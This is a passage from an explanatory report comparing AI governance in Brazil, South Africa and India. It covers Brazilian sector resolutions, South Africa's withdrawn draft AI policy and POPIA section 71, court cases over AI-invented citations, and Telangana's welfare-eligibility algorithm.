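| National Justice Council Resolution 615/2025 | Classify AI systems by risk, test them, and keep judges in control of decisions | Courts and judges, apart from the Supreme Court | The council and the courts' own disciplinary offices | Disciplinary proceedings |
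| Federal Council of Medicine Resolution 2454/2026 | Use AI only as support, with a doctor making the final decision | Doctors, and medical institutions that develop or hire AI | Regional medical councils, with appeals to the federal one | From a private warning to loss of the licence |
| Anatel Resolution 777/2025, article 40 | Observe eight principles when using AI | Telecoms operators and service providers | Anatel | From a warning to a fine of 50 million reais per breach, or loss of the right to operate |

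The council's rules for courts are the most detailed of the three. They ban systems that do not allow human review, predict from people's traits whether they will commit a crime, rank people to decide how believable their claims are, or read emotions from biometric data. Judges may use generative AI to help draft rulings, but Chambers stresses that they must review and validate the result. Suppliers that want to sell to courts may have to accept audits and document their models.

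Some courts already use such tools widely. The Superior Court of Justice, which hears appeals on federal law, introduced a generative assistant called STJ Logos in February 2025 to help its judges' offices analyse appeals and draft texts. In 2023 the council opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The new resolution makes such errors easier to trace, because the court's internal system must record when a judge uses generative AI to draft a ruling. But the judge need not mention it in the ruling, so the losing party may never learn of it. That party can still appeal, which is a better remedy than most people have against an automated decision.

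The medical rules took effect on 26 August 2026. According to TozziniFreire, AI may not communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to a patient. For example, a radiologist can use software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, but the software may not send the patient a message saying the spot is cancer. Hospitals and clinics that build AI or obtain it from a supplier must also have internal procedures to check its safety and quality. The rules had been in force for only three months by the end of November, so there has been little time for disciplinary cases.

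The main weakness of the medical council's rules is that the council has little power outside its profession. A doctor who lets a chatbot deliver diagnoses can lose their licence, but the council does not license technology companies that offer the same chatbot to people at home. Anvisa, the health products regulator, fills part of the gap by regulating software sold as a medical device. A general chatbot that answers questions about symptoms may fall outside both regimes if its maker does not sell it for medical use. The doctor may also be the wrong person to hold responsible for a hidden fault in the model, since neither the doctor nor the council can easily inspect it.

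In May 2024 a Supreme Court justice suspended the same council's resolution restricting an abortion procedure, finding signs that the council had exceeded its authority. A software company could raise a similar objection if the council tried to apply the AI rules to it directly. Doctors also elect most of the people who judge them, a closeness that weakened India's former Medical Council too. Disciplining a doctor does not compensate patients. They would have to sue under civil or consumer law, where a breach of the AI rules might count as evidence of negligence.

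### What changed when principles became binding

Article 40 of Anatel's regulation is the closest Brazil has come to giving an ethics charter legal force. Anatel published it on 30 April 2025 in a general overhaul of its rules for telecoms services. Its eight principles require AI to be reliable, fair, sustainable and non-discriminatory, and to respect pluralism, personal data, fundamental rights and democratic values. The principles also require companies to be open about how their AI works and able to explain it. According to TozziniFreire, they apply to everything from managing networks to detecting fraud and answering customers automatically.

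Suppose an operator uses software to decide which customers may have a monthly contract and which must pay in advance, and the software turns down far more people from poor neighbourhoods. Under the 2021 strategy, a ministry could only have encouraged the operator to do better. Now a named party is responsible for the duty, and Article 40 lets Anatel enforce the principles through its existing powers to demand records, open a case and impose a fine.

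It does not tell the operator what "fairness" requires. As in the bank example, there is no measure of whether the gap between neighbourhoods is a breach, so the operator could challenge in court a fine based on that word alone. Other principles add little because they repeat existing law. The LGPD already protects customers' data, and the 1997 telecoms law gives users the right not to face discrimination in access to services.

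No Anatel penalty based on article 40 has come to light. Operators may be complying, but the article's wording gives inspectors little to test them against. Anatel has been considering more specific rules for overseeing AI systems, including high-risk ones, under public consultation 31/2025. The law firm Demarest's briefing *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) still described them as forthcoming in March 2026.

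So far, article 40 has changed who can question an operator about its AI more than it has changed the operator's duties. The change in legal status may still affect what companies do before anything goes wrong, because an operator that has to answer to Anatel for "explainability" has a reason to keep test results and record why it chose a system. Chambers describes a wider move in Brazil towards asking companies for such evidence, and warns that ethical commitments alone may offer limited protection when someone challenges a decision.

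## South Africa's AI policy framework and the withdrawn draft

South Africa is further from a general AI law than India or Brazil. Its only national statement on AI is a short policy framework from August 2024. The government published a much fuller draft policy on 10 April 2026, but the minister withdrew it 16 days later because some of its references did not exist. The draft proposed more new oversight bodies than India or Brazil, but the government had not worked out where most would get their powers.

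### The framework of August 2024

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released the framework for public input on 14 August 2024, according to Madondo, in *The National AI Policy Framework*, a note from the law firm Werksmans. The *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) has twelve "strategic pillars":

- talent, digital infrastructure, research and innovation, and the use of AI in government;
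- ethical guidelines, privacy and data protection, safety and security, transparency and explainability, and fairness;
- human control of technology, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values.

The OECD also counts twelve, but some accounts give nine, probably because the contents page omits the last three.

Each pillar consists of an aim and a few short proposals. Under fairness, the department wanted to "develop methods to identify and mitigate biases" and to have AI systems trained on data that represents all demographics. As in Brazil's 2021 strategy, the proposals do not specify who should carry them out. The framework has no deadlines, budget or penalties.

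The department called the framework a first step towards a national AI policy, which would be the basis for regulations and "potentially an AI Act". It also left strategies for fields such as health, education and finance until after the policy. Hypertext's *Choice insights from South Africa's incoming AI policy* (2024) pointed out that the framework did not call for any specific policies. In *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) of Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, asked for clearer plans to carry out the framework.

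Comments closed on 29 November 2024, according to Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework*. The department received 32 submissions, far fewer than India's draft guidelines drew, and took almost 16 months to get a draft policy through Cabinet.

### What the 2026 draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is 86 pages long and reduces the twelve pillars to six. Cabinet had approved it only for public comment, and the department called it a "work-in-progress" with deliberately open-ended wording. The text includes the sentence "The guidelines espoused in this policy must be followed", but nobody could have enforced this because the draft was not binding law, as Coelho, Ramages and colleagues (2026) explained in *South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy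 published for public comment*.

Some of the draft's requirements were nevertheless more specific than the framework's. Organisations using AI would have to name an official or entity accountable for each system, and tell people in plain language when an automated decision affected them. Developers and users of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, would have to make the results "sufficiently explainable". A bank that refused a loan would therefore have to explain the decision to the applicant, whereas Brazil's bill leaves this open. The department did not define "sufficiently", and proposed no fine for a bank that gave no explanation.

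The department wanted to set up seven bodies. Five of them would have had some part in enforcement:

- A National AI Commission, or National AI Office, would coordinate policy and monitor progress.
- An AI Ethics Board would "enforce ethical governance" on bias, privacy and fairness.
- An AI Regulatory Authority would monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates.
- An AI Ombudsperson would let people challenge automated decisions and receive redress.
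- An AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people harmed by AI where it is hard to determine who is liable.

The other two were a safety institute for research and guidelines, and a centre that would use AI to monitor public services. Existing regulators would continue to oversee their own fields and meet in a coordinating forum. The telecoms regulator ICASA, for example, would require its licensees to assess the effects of high-risk algorithms.

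The draft did not clearly divide responsibilities among institutions. The Ethics Board, the Regulatory Authority and the existing Human Rights Commission would all have dealt with bias. The department also gave itself responsibility for regulating AI, and in one passage called the Regulatory Authority a "Regulatory Council". It had not chosen an approach to regulation either, and marked several alternatives "OPTION". One was legislation, "in sectors where it is appropriate".

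### Which bodies would have needed an act

The policy itself would not have given any of the new bodies legal powers. Under the South African Constitution, public bodies may use only the powers that the law gives them, and a Cabinet policy is not a law. The department suggested that the Commission and the Ethics Board could be non-profit companies, which the government can set up without a new statute. It did not specify which bodies would need a statute, but their tasks give a good indication.

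| Body | What the government could do without a new act | What would need an act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Commission or Office | Coordinate departments, publish guidelines | Give binding instructions to companies or independent regulators |
| AI Ethics Board | Advise, publish opinions | Issue rulings or penalties |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit and certify companies that volunteer | Demand records, inspect systems, impose fines |
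| AI Ombudsperson | Receive complaints, mediate | Overturn a private company's decision, order compensation |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Little beyond planning | Collect a levy, give victims a right to payment |

The Ethics Board's likely powers fell furthest short of its title. As a non-profit company, it could have criticised a bank's lending model but could not have ordered the bank to change it.

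The Superfund attracted the most attention. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* called it the centrepiece of the draft and noted that the fund it was modelled on, the Road Accident Fund, was "embattled". The Road Accident Fund has its own statute and gets most of its money from a levy on fuel, which nearly every driver pays. AI has no equally obvious thing to tax, and the department did not specify who would pay.

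The fund would have helped people whom other remedies miss, such as a patient harmed by a system whose developer, supplier and hospital all blame one another. But it could also have rewarded bad record-keeping, because a company that kept no logs would make liability harder to determine and so might pass the cost of its mistakes on to the fund. Parliament could reduce that risk by letting the fund pay victims and then recover the money from companies that had failed to keep records.

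The department planned to start designing and funding these institutions in the 2026/27 financial year, which runs from April to March, and to carry out the remaining measures in 2027/28. This timetable was unrealistic from the start, because the policy itself was due to be finalised in 2025/26, which ended ten days before the draft came out.

### Six references out of 67

The news site News24 discovered that the draft cited "completely fictitious" academic journals, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which reports up to six invented references. Six would be about 9% of the 67 entries in the reference list, or about 15% of the 39 that remain after excluding 28 submissions on the 2024 framework from companies, public bodies and individuals.

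The six invented references did little to support the draft's proposals, because hardly any of the draft relies on citations. All 24 footnotes are in the first 21 pages, and 22 of them accompany definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning. The pages on the new bodies cite no research, so deleting the invented references would not have changed the proposals for the Superfund or the Regulatory Authority.

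The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal on X on 26 April, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). In the statement, which the government news agency SAnews carried in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control.

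The formal steps took longer. On 5 June the government announced that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal so that the policy could be reworked to establish national standards on the ethical use of AI (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). The notice in the Government Gazette is dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. By then the department had suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated, and was enforcing an internal policy on its staff's use of AI.

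In September Malatsi explained how the references had got past the reviewers, saying "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) uses as a title. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we were very, very robust" in giving the department feedback from the first draft onwards. Both statements can be true if the minister's side concentrated on the proposals and assumed that the officials had checked the sources.

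The draft had called for human oversight of critical AI decisions, "especially in Generative AI". The department's staff did not follow that principle when drafting it, apparently because nobody was specifically assigned to check the references. The two officials were suspended under the ordinary rules of public employment, which already provided for an investigator and sanctions.

### A redraft behind closed doors

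In its presentation on the review, the department said it aimed to submit a new version to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. The rewrite involves a new advisory panel. By late July, the government planned instead to provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. Like India's reliance on sectoral regulators, this approach would suit banking better than hiring. It also leaves the future of the proposed Regulatory Authority and Ombudsperson in doubt.

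The dates then slipped. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the new draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027. Two days later, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the public will not see the draft until Cabinet approves it for comment.

Members of parliament have had no better access. In November the officials rewriting the policy told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI act. Its chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, had argued in July that countries should treat AI governance as a strategic advantage rather than a constraint on innovation (Mzekandaba,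 *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*, 2026).

### From policy to act

A South African policy usually becomes law in these steps:

1. Cabinet approves a draft policy for public comment. The department revises it, and Cabinet adopts the final version.
2. The department drafts a bill, and state law advisers check that it is constitutional. Cabinet approves it for comment and later for submission to parliament.
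3. A committee of the National Assembly holds public hearings and may amend the bill. The Assembly votes, and the bill goes to the National Council of Provinces, the second house.
4. The president signs the bill, or returns it to the Assembly if it may be unconstitutional.
5. The act takes effect on publication or on a later date set under it. Ministers or regulators often have to write detailed rules before companies can comply.

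Bringing a signed law into force can be the slowest step in South African lawmaking. The president signed the country's data protection law in 2013, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until July 2021. The Cybercrimes Act took less time, but most of it still came into force only in December 2021, nearly five years after it was introduced in parliament in February 2017.

If Cabinet approves the new AI policy for comment in March 2027 and adopts the final version at the end of that year, a bill might reach parliament in late 2028. A general election is due in 2029, and bills still before the Assembly lapse when its term ends unless the new Assembly revives them. If the new parliament revived the bill quickly and passed it in 2030, companies could face enforceable duties in 2031. If the bill took as long as the Cybercrimes Act, those duties would begin in late 2033.

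MPs could save time by not waiting for the policy, since the Constitution does not require one before a bill. A committee of the Assembly may introduce its own bill to create a regulator, which a Brazilian senator's bill cannot safely do. The main restriction in South Africa is that only the finance minister may propose taxes and levies, so the committee could not create a levy for the Superfund by itself. If it introduced a bill in the second half of 2027 and parliament passed it in 2028, the first duties under an AI act could begin in early 2029, which is about the earliest realistic date. This assumes that the committee can draft a complex law with little help from the department.

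When the first draft came out, Fasken expected sectoral strategies and supporting regulatory frameworks to begin in 2027/28 (*South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, 2026). Those that depend on the national policy will now probably slip by at least a year. Regulators could act sooner by making AI rules under the statutes they already administer.

### Weak capacity or working scrutiny?

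The department responsible for AI policy published a draft with invented sources, and neither the minister's reviewers nor Cabinet noticed. A careful reader could check the 67 references in a day or two without any knowledge of machine learning, so the mistake is evidence of poor procedure more than of a shortage of experts. The draft's contents are better evidence of weak state capacity to regulate AI. After almost 16 months of work, the department had not decided which bodies would do what, how to fund them or whether it wanted legislation. It has also missed its own deadlines before and after the scandal.

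The more favourable reading is that public consultation worked. The government published the draft with its reference list, journalists checked it, and the minister withdrew it within 16 days, before it could shape any rules. The law firm DLA Piper asked in *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) whether the withdrawal might even be an opportunity. It could be, if the department uses the time to settle the powers and funding of the proposed bodies.

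However, the effective scrutiny came from the press and concerned the bibliography. The withdrawal cut short the consultation in which lawyers, companies and civil society groups could have examined the Superfund or asked how an Ethics Board without legal powers would enforce anything. Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argues in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the new draft must win back public trust. Keeping the draft from MPs makes that harder and prevents outsiders from catching any new mistakes until Cabinet has approved it.

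Both readings therefore fit the events of April, but what has happened since supports the first more strongly. The government responded to the false references with suspensions and an internal AI policy, which may well prevent a repeat. But it has not yet shown that it can decide who should enforce its AI principles and what powers they should have.

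## South Africa's data protection law and other rules that already apply to AI

South Africa's binding rule on automated decisions predates its AI policy framework. The rule is section 71 of the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA), and organisations have had to comply with it since July 2021. The Information Regulator, an independent authority, enforces the Act in every sector. Banks, lawyers, doctors and suppliers of medical devices also answer to their own regulators or professional bodies, and some of their older rules cover AI without mentioning it.

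### What section 71 forbids

Section 71 applies to decisions that have legal consequences for a person or affect them substantially. An organisation may not base such a decision solely on automated processing meant to profile the person, for example their creditworthiness, health, reliability or performance at work. This default is stricter than the one in Brazil's data protection law, which allows such decisions but lets people request a review. India's Act has no equivalent.

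The exceptions greatly narrow the ban. An organisation may let software decide alone in connection with a contract if the person gets what they asked for, or if the organisation takes "appropriate measures" to protect their interests. It may also do so where a law or code of conduct governs the decision and specifies such measures. For contracts, the Act requires the measures to let the person make representations about the decision and to give them enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so.

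A bank whose software approves a loan therefore has no further duty to the applicant under section 71. If the software refuses the loan, the bank must let the applicant respond and must explain the software's logic well enough for the response to be useful. For example, an applicant who learned that an old debt had counted against them could show that they had repaid it. The withdrawn draft AI policy would have required "sufficiently explainable" results for credit scoring, a duty similar to the one section 71 already imposes.

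It is unclear how much the bank must reveal. *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025) points out that the Act does not explicitly grant a right to an explanation, which leaves it uncertain how people can understand or contest a decision. A list of the main factors might let an applicant correct a wrong debt record, but not show that the model gave one factor unreasonable weight. The Act also doesn't require a human to read the applicant's response. The word "solely" leaves the same loophole as in Brazil's law, since a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee nominally sign off on the decision.

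The Information Regulator could settle some of these questions without parliament by issuing a code of conduct for lenders. A code binds the whole industry or profession it names, and breaching it counts as breaching the Act. The Regulator must decide on an industry's application for a code within 13 weeks.

No published decision is known to apply section 71 to an AI system. The Information Regulator's online list, *Enforcement Notices*, is a poor guide because it gives names and dates without describing the cases and omits some notices that the Regulator has announced elsewhere. The Regulator may also help the parties settle a complaint before it investigates, which would leave no decision to publish.

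### From a complaint to a fine

The Act sets out the procedure for all breaches, including those of section 71:

1. Anyone may complain in writing, whether or not the breach affected them. The Regulator may also start an investigation on its own initiative.
2. The Regulator can summon witnesses and compel them to produce records, as a High Court can. With a warrant, it can search premises.
3. It may refer the case to its Enforcement Committee, which makes a finding and recommends what to do.
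4. It can then serve an enforcement notice, which orders the organisation to take certain steps or to stop processing the data. The organisation has 30 days to appeal to the High Court, and an appeal normally suspends the notice.
5. Disobeying the notice is an offence. The Regulator can respond with an infringement notice that imposes a fine of up to 10 million rand. The organisation has 30 days to pay, agree on instalments or choose a criminal trial.
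6. If it does none of these, the Regulator can file a statement with a court, which gives the fine the force of a civil judgment.

The fifth step is the weak point because the Regulator can fine an organisation only for an alleged offence, and a breach of section 71 is not itself an offence. A bank could unlawfully refuse thousands of loans, receive an enforcement notice, obey it and owe no fine. Even the maximum fine is less than a tenth of the cap in Brazil's data protection law. A large lender would have more to fear from an order to stop using its scoring software, or from a criminal conviction for disobeying a notice, which carries up to ten years in prison.

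The Act is stronger on redress. People can sue for damages without proving that the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, and a court may compensate them for distress as well as financial loss. The Regulator can bring the case for them if they ask, which helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. The organisation can defend itself by showing that compliance was not reasonably practicable.

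Section 71 has all five elements of enforcement, but the duty it imposes is procedural and does not specify which measure of fairness a lender's model must meet.

### Most of the money remains unpaid

The Regulator's first fine, one of its largest, was against the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development. After a cyberattack on the department in 2021, the Regulator found that the department had failed to renew its antivirus and other security licences. In May 2023 the Regulator gave it 31 days to prove that it had renewed them. SAnews' *Information Regulator fines Justice Department* (2023) reports that the Regulator fined the department 5 million rand in July because it had not complied.

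The department has not paid the fine. In September 2023 it applied to a court to overturn it, according to *Justice department takes Info Regulator to court over R5-million fine* (Ndlovu, 2023). After a briefing by the Regulator, *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* (BusinessTech, 2026) reported that the case was still in dispute. The table combines BusinessTech's figures with those in *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

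| Organisation fined | Rand | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 5,000,000 | Unpaid; court case continuing |
| Department of Basic Education | 5,000,000 | High Court set it aside; Regulator still contesting this |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | 500,000 | Court halved it; Regulator trying to recover it |
| FT Rams Consulting | 100,000 | Unpaid; Regulator trying to recover it |
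| Electoral Commission | 100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | 100,000 | Paid |

The organisations had paid 200,000 rand of the 10.8 million rand in these six fines, or less than 2%. None of the cases described in Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026) was about AI. Lancet had failed to report security breaches, for instance, and FT Rams had kept sending marketing emails to people who had opted out.

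The education department's fine concerned the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers. The High Court in Pretoria set aside both the enforcement notice and the fine in December 2025 (Information Regulator, *The Regulator to Study the Court Judgment*, 2025). In June 2026 the court also refused the Regulator leave to appeal, according to the law firm Michalsons, but the Regulator is pursuing the case further.

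The Blouberg case offers some guidance on how a court might treat a fine over AI. The municipality had published a staff member's personal information on its website. According to a statement by the Information Regulator (2026), the judge reduced the fine because the breach affected only one person, the municipality had removed the information, and it had no previous violations. An unlawful lending model could affect thousands of people, so the first reason would not help the bank.

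Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Regulator, says the Act's weakness is the time it allows for compliance. Public bodies often comply before the deadline in the Regulator's notice, and the Regulator then cannot fine them. This is partly a success, since a person wrongly denied information about a decision may finally get it. But an organisation that expects a warning before any fine has little reason to obey the law until the Regulator notices a breach. The Regulator has proposed amending the Act so that it can impose fines immediately.

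The Information Regulator can already fine an organisation without waiting for it to ignore an enforcement notice, if the breach itself is an offence. *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator fined First National Bank 1 million rand at the same time as it served an enforcement notice. The bank's app had exposed the details of 88 home loan applicants, including nine account numbers, to 696 people. Serious mishandling of account numbers is an offence under section 105. If parliament also made it an offence to breach section 71, on automated decisions, the regulator could fine a bank for its first unlawful refusal.

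### The Regulator's work on AI

The Regulator received more than 3,800 complaints last year, about a tenth of them on direct marketing, according to Michalsons. It has also received more than 8,000 reports of security breaches in total. The Act requires organisations to report breaches, but a bank has no similar duty to report automated refusals to the Regulator, and these are harder for people to notice than unwanted marketing.

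In September 2026, the Regulator's leaders discussed AI in *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Tshepo Boikanyo, the executive responsible for POPIA, said that AI models often keep personal information longer than its original purpose allows. Mukelani Dimba, who heads education and communication, called for thorough audits of how AI systems process personal data. He added that developers tend to invite the Regulator into sandboxes too late, when they are about to scale up. None of the leaders cited an enforcement case about AI.

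Tlakula said that the lack of a national AI policy makes it "a free for all". That overstates the gap, because section 71 already binds every bank and employer that makes such decisions, and a national policy would not be binding. The Regulator can also carry out the audits Dimba wants, because the Act lets it assess any organisation's data processing without waiting for a complaint and demand the information it needs. The fine against First National Bank followed such an assessment. Assessing a large lender's scoring software would show whether refused applicants get the information they are entitled to.

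Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the Information Regulator's first members, does not want it to become the national AI regulator as well. He would prefer an independent AI body that works with the Regulator on data matters, according to *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Brazil's pending AI bills take the opposite approach. Under either model, the Information Regulator would still enforce section 71 unless parliament changed the Act.

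### AI in finance

In South Africa, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority oversees how financial firms treat customers, and the Prudential Authority, part of the central bank, oversees whether they are financially sound. In November 2025 they published their first joint study of AI. It relied mainly on a voluntary survey from October to December 2024, according to Moonstone's *FSCA and PA publish comprehensive study into AI use in financial sector*. Of about 2,100 respondents in banking, insurance, investments, pensions, lending and other fields, 220 (10.6%) used AI.

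AI use varies widely around the average. InsuranceBiz Africa's *FSCA & PA release report on Artificial Intelligence in SA' financial sector* puts it at 52% for banks and 50% for payment providers. The answers are two years old and came from firms that chose to respond, so current use is probably higher. Even so, they suggest that a supervisor could cover much of the AI in finance by starting with the banks.

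After the study, the authorities promised a discussion paper on the main regulatory questions. They can issue binding standards, but it is unclear whether they have issued any on AI since. Their joint standard on managing IT risk, in force since November 2024, applies to AI systems as to other software, but they did not write it to deal with unfair refusals.

The older National Credit Act of 2005 does more for refused applicants. It lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but forbids them to sort applicants by race, sex or any other ground on which the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination. Refused applicants can also ask for the dominant reason in writing, even if a human made the decision. The ban on sorting is one of the more specific fairness duties in the three countries, because an inspector can check which factors a model uses. It is less clear how the Act treats a model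 that ignores sex but approves far fewer women because it relies on something correlated with sex, such as income.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have dealt with misuse of AI more visibly than the Information Regulator has. *South Africa*, a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, notes that the country has no rule aimed at AI in legal proceedings. Judges have relied instead on a lawyer's duty not to mislead the court. The Legal Practice Council, the profession's regulator, enforces this duty as part of the code of conduct for lawyers. The duty applies in the same way whether a lawyer invents a case or copies one that a chatbot invented.

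In *Mavundla*, a dispute involving the KwaZulu-Natal provincial government, lawyers seeking leave to appeal cited nine cases. The judge could not find some of them and asked two court researchers to check all nine. The researchers found only two, one with the wrong citation, according to Werksmans. In January 2025 the judge referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council and ordered the law firm to pay for the extra hearings itself.

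Five months later, Acting Judge DJ Smit was drafting a judgment in a dispute over a precious metals refining licence when he noticed that two cases cited by the applicant, Northbound Processing, did not exist. He asked Northbound's counsel whether they were AI hallucinations, and counsel replied that "it appears to be so" (Venter, 2025). Northbound won an interim order for the release of the licence, but Smit referred its legal team to the Council. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Another episode of fabricated citations, real repercussions* (2025), a law firm's note, concludes that lawyers can expect a referral even if they apologise or meant well.

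The old duty works here because it is precise and a breach is easy to prove. A judge or an opponent can check within minutes whether a cited case exists. The lawyer who signed the document is responsible for it, so nobody has to work out whether the chatbot's developer is to blame. *AI misuse shakes South African courtrooms* (Ndlovu, 2025) reports that the Council was still drafting an AI policy in July 2025. The judges did not have to wait for that policy. However, a referral only begins an investigation, so the costs order in *Mavundla* is stronger evidence of a penalty.

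The duty is harder to apply when the person deciding the case has used AI. In 2026, appeal judges in Johannesburg found at least 11 false or inaccurate citations in a judgment by Acting Judge Themba Khaba about where two parents should send their children to school, but they upheld the outcome. One of the appeal judges, Ingrid Opperman, referred Khaba to the Legal Practice Council, according to *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment* (Broughton, 2026). The article adds that acting judges are not clearly subject to the disciplinary process of the Judicial Service Commission, which handles complaints about permanent judges.

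Other cases arose outside the ordinary courts:

- In July 2026 the Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees because the chairperson's rulings may have relied on AI-generated authorities (Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*).
- In October it criticised a commissioner at the state's labour arbitration body for relying on a judgment that did not exist. The court held that his ruling was void, but on the separate ground that insolvency protections barred the claim (Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination*).

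In these cases the courts could protect the parties by reviewing or halting the proceedings, whether or not anyone disciplined the person who had used AI. The South African judiciary's own AI policy was still a draft in October 2026 (Mawson, 2026, *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*). Binding rules already require Brazil's courts to log AI use.

### Medical devices and health professionals

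Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment is a medical device under South African law. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), guidance from the health products regulator, explains how the existing rules apply. A company that makes or imports such software needs an establishment licence and must list its devices. SAHPRA sorts devices into four risk classes and, for the upper two, expects proof of approval from the World Health Organization or one of six foreign jurisdictions, including Brazil.

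SAHPRA also asks whether software trained on foreign data works equally well for South African patients. Manufacturers can test this by comparing error rates between groups of patients, which makes it far easier to test than a general principle of fairness. If a device falls short once it is on the market, SAHPRA can demand corrections or suspend the device's authorisation.

When SAHPRA published its guidance in September 2025, it had not begun to register individual medical devices, although the regulations date from 2016. It licensed companies instead, so it depended heavily on foreign regulators' checks of high-risk software. Those regulators may never have tested the software on South African patients.

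The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) has separate ethical guidelines on AI for doctors and other health workers, known as Booklet 20, which it announced in *Updated Ethical Guidelines*. The council can discipline the professionals it registers. Its *Guidelines on patient recordkeeping* describes those guidelines as part of the standard it uses to judge complaints of misconduct. If it treats Booklet 20 the same way, a doctor who ignores the booklet could face a disciplinary case, though, as in Brazil, a software company could not.

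## When the government is the user: police face recognition and welfare algorithms

A government can follow its own AI principles without a new law, because a minister can tell a department to test its software, explain its decisions and stop using a system that fails. The way welfare agencies and police forces use AI therefore shows how seriously a government takes its charter, but only if that government controls them. India's best-documented welfare algorithm belongs to a state government and Brazil's best-known face recognition network belongs to a city, and the ministries that wrote the national principles cannot give orders to either.

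### What the data protection laws exempt

Data protection law would be the obvious check on these systems, but all three countries exempt some of what the state does.

| Country | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| India | "such instrumentality of the State as the Central Government may notify" | The central government can take a whole agency outside the Act, on grounds such as state security and public order. A separate clause lifts most duties from anyone processing data to prevent or investigate offences. |
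| Brazil | Processing "exclusively" for public security, defence, state security or criminal investigation | The law leaves this processing to a separate statute. The ANPD can still issue opinions and ask for impact assessments. |
| South Africa | "to the extent that adequate safeguards have been established in legislation" | Police work by public bodies escapes the Act only where another statute protects the data. |

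South Africa's exemption is the narrowest on paper. A police force that used face recognition without a statute containing safeguards would still be subject to the Act, including its limits on automated decisions. India's exemption is the broadest, since the government can exempt an agency by notification without providing any safeguards in place of the law. Brazil's exemption applies without the rules that were supposed to accompany it, because the separate statute on public security data is not known to be in force.

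Welfare falls outside these security exemptions. But India's Act allows the state to process data for subsidies and benefits without consent, and most of the Act's duties are not yet in force. People who lost benefits because of an algorithm had to rely on older law.

### How Telangana matched poor families to other people's cars

Police in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern Indian state of Telangana, first used a system called Samagra Vedika in 2016 to build profiles of people of interest. The state, which has more than 30 million residents, tried it for subsidised food the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists.

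A family qualifies for a food security card if its income is below a set limit, it owns no four-wheeled vehicle or business, and no member has a regular job. Samagra Vedika checks these conditions by searching as many as 30 government databases. The databases have no shared, reliable way of recording names and addresses, so the software estimates whether two records describe the same person. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) explains that this technique, "entity resolution", uses machine learning to merge the databases. If the software finds a close enough match to a disqualifying record, it marks the family as ineligible.

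It is hard to decide how closely names must match. A setting loose enough to catch car owners whose names the transport office spelled differently also confuses strangers with similar names. Samagra Vedika matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials had cancelled the family's card in 2016, and in 2021 they cited the car in refusing a new one. His widow, Bismillah Bee, later traced the car's real owner through its registration number. The officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, then rejected her again, saying the family earned too much, which the investigation found to be untrue.

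Officials formally made every decision, but they had to consult the software first and supply reasons and evidence to overrule it. Disagreeing with the software therefore took more work than agreeing with it, and Pulitzer Center reports that officials often sided with the algorithm even when families had proof.

### The court-ordered recheck

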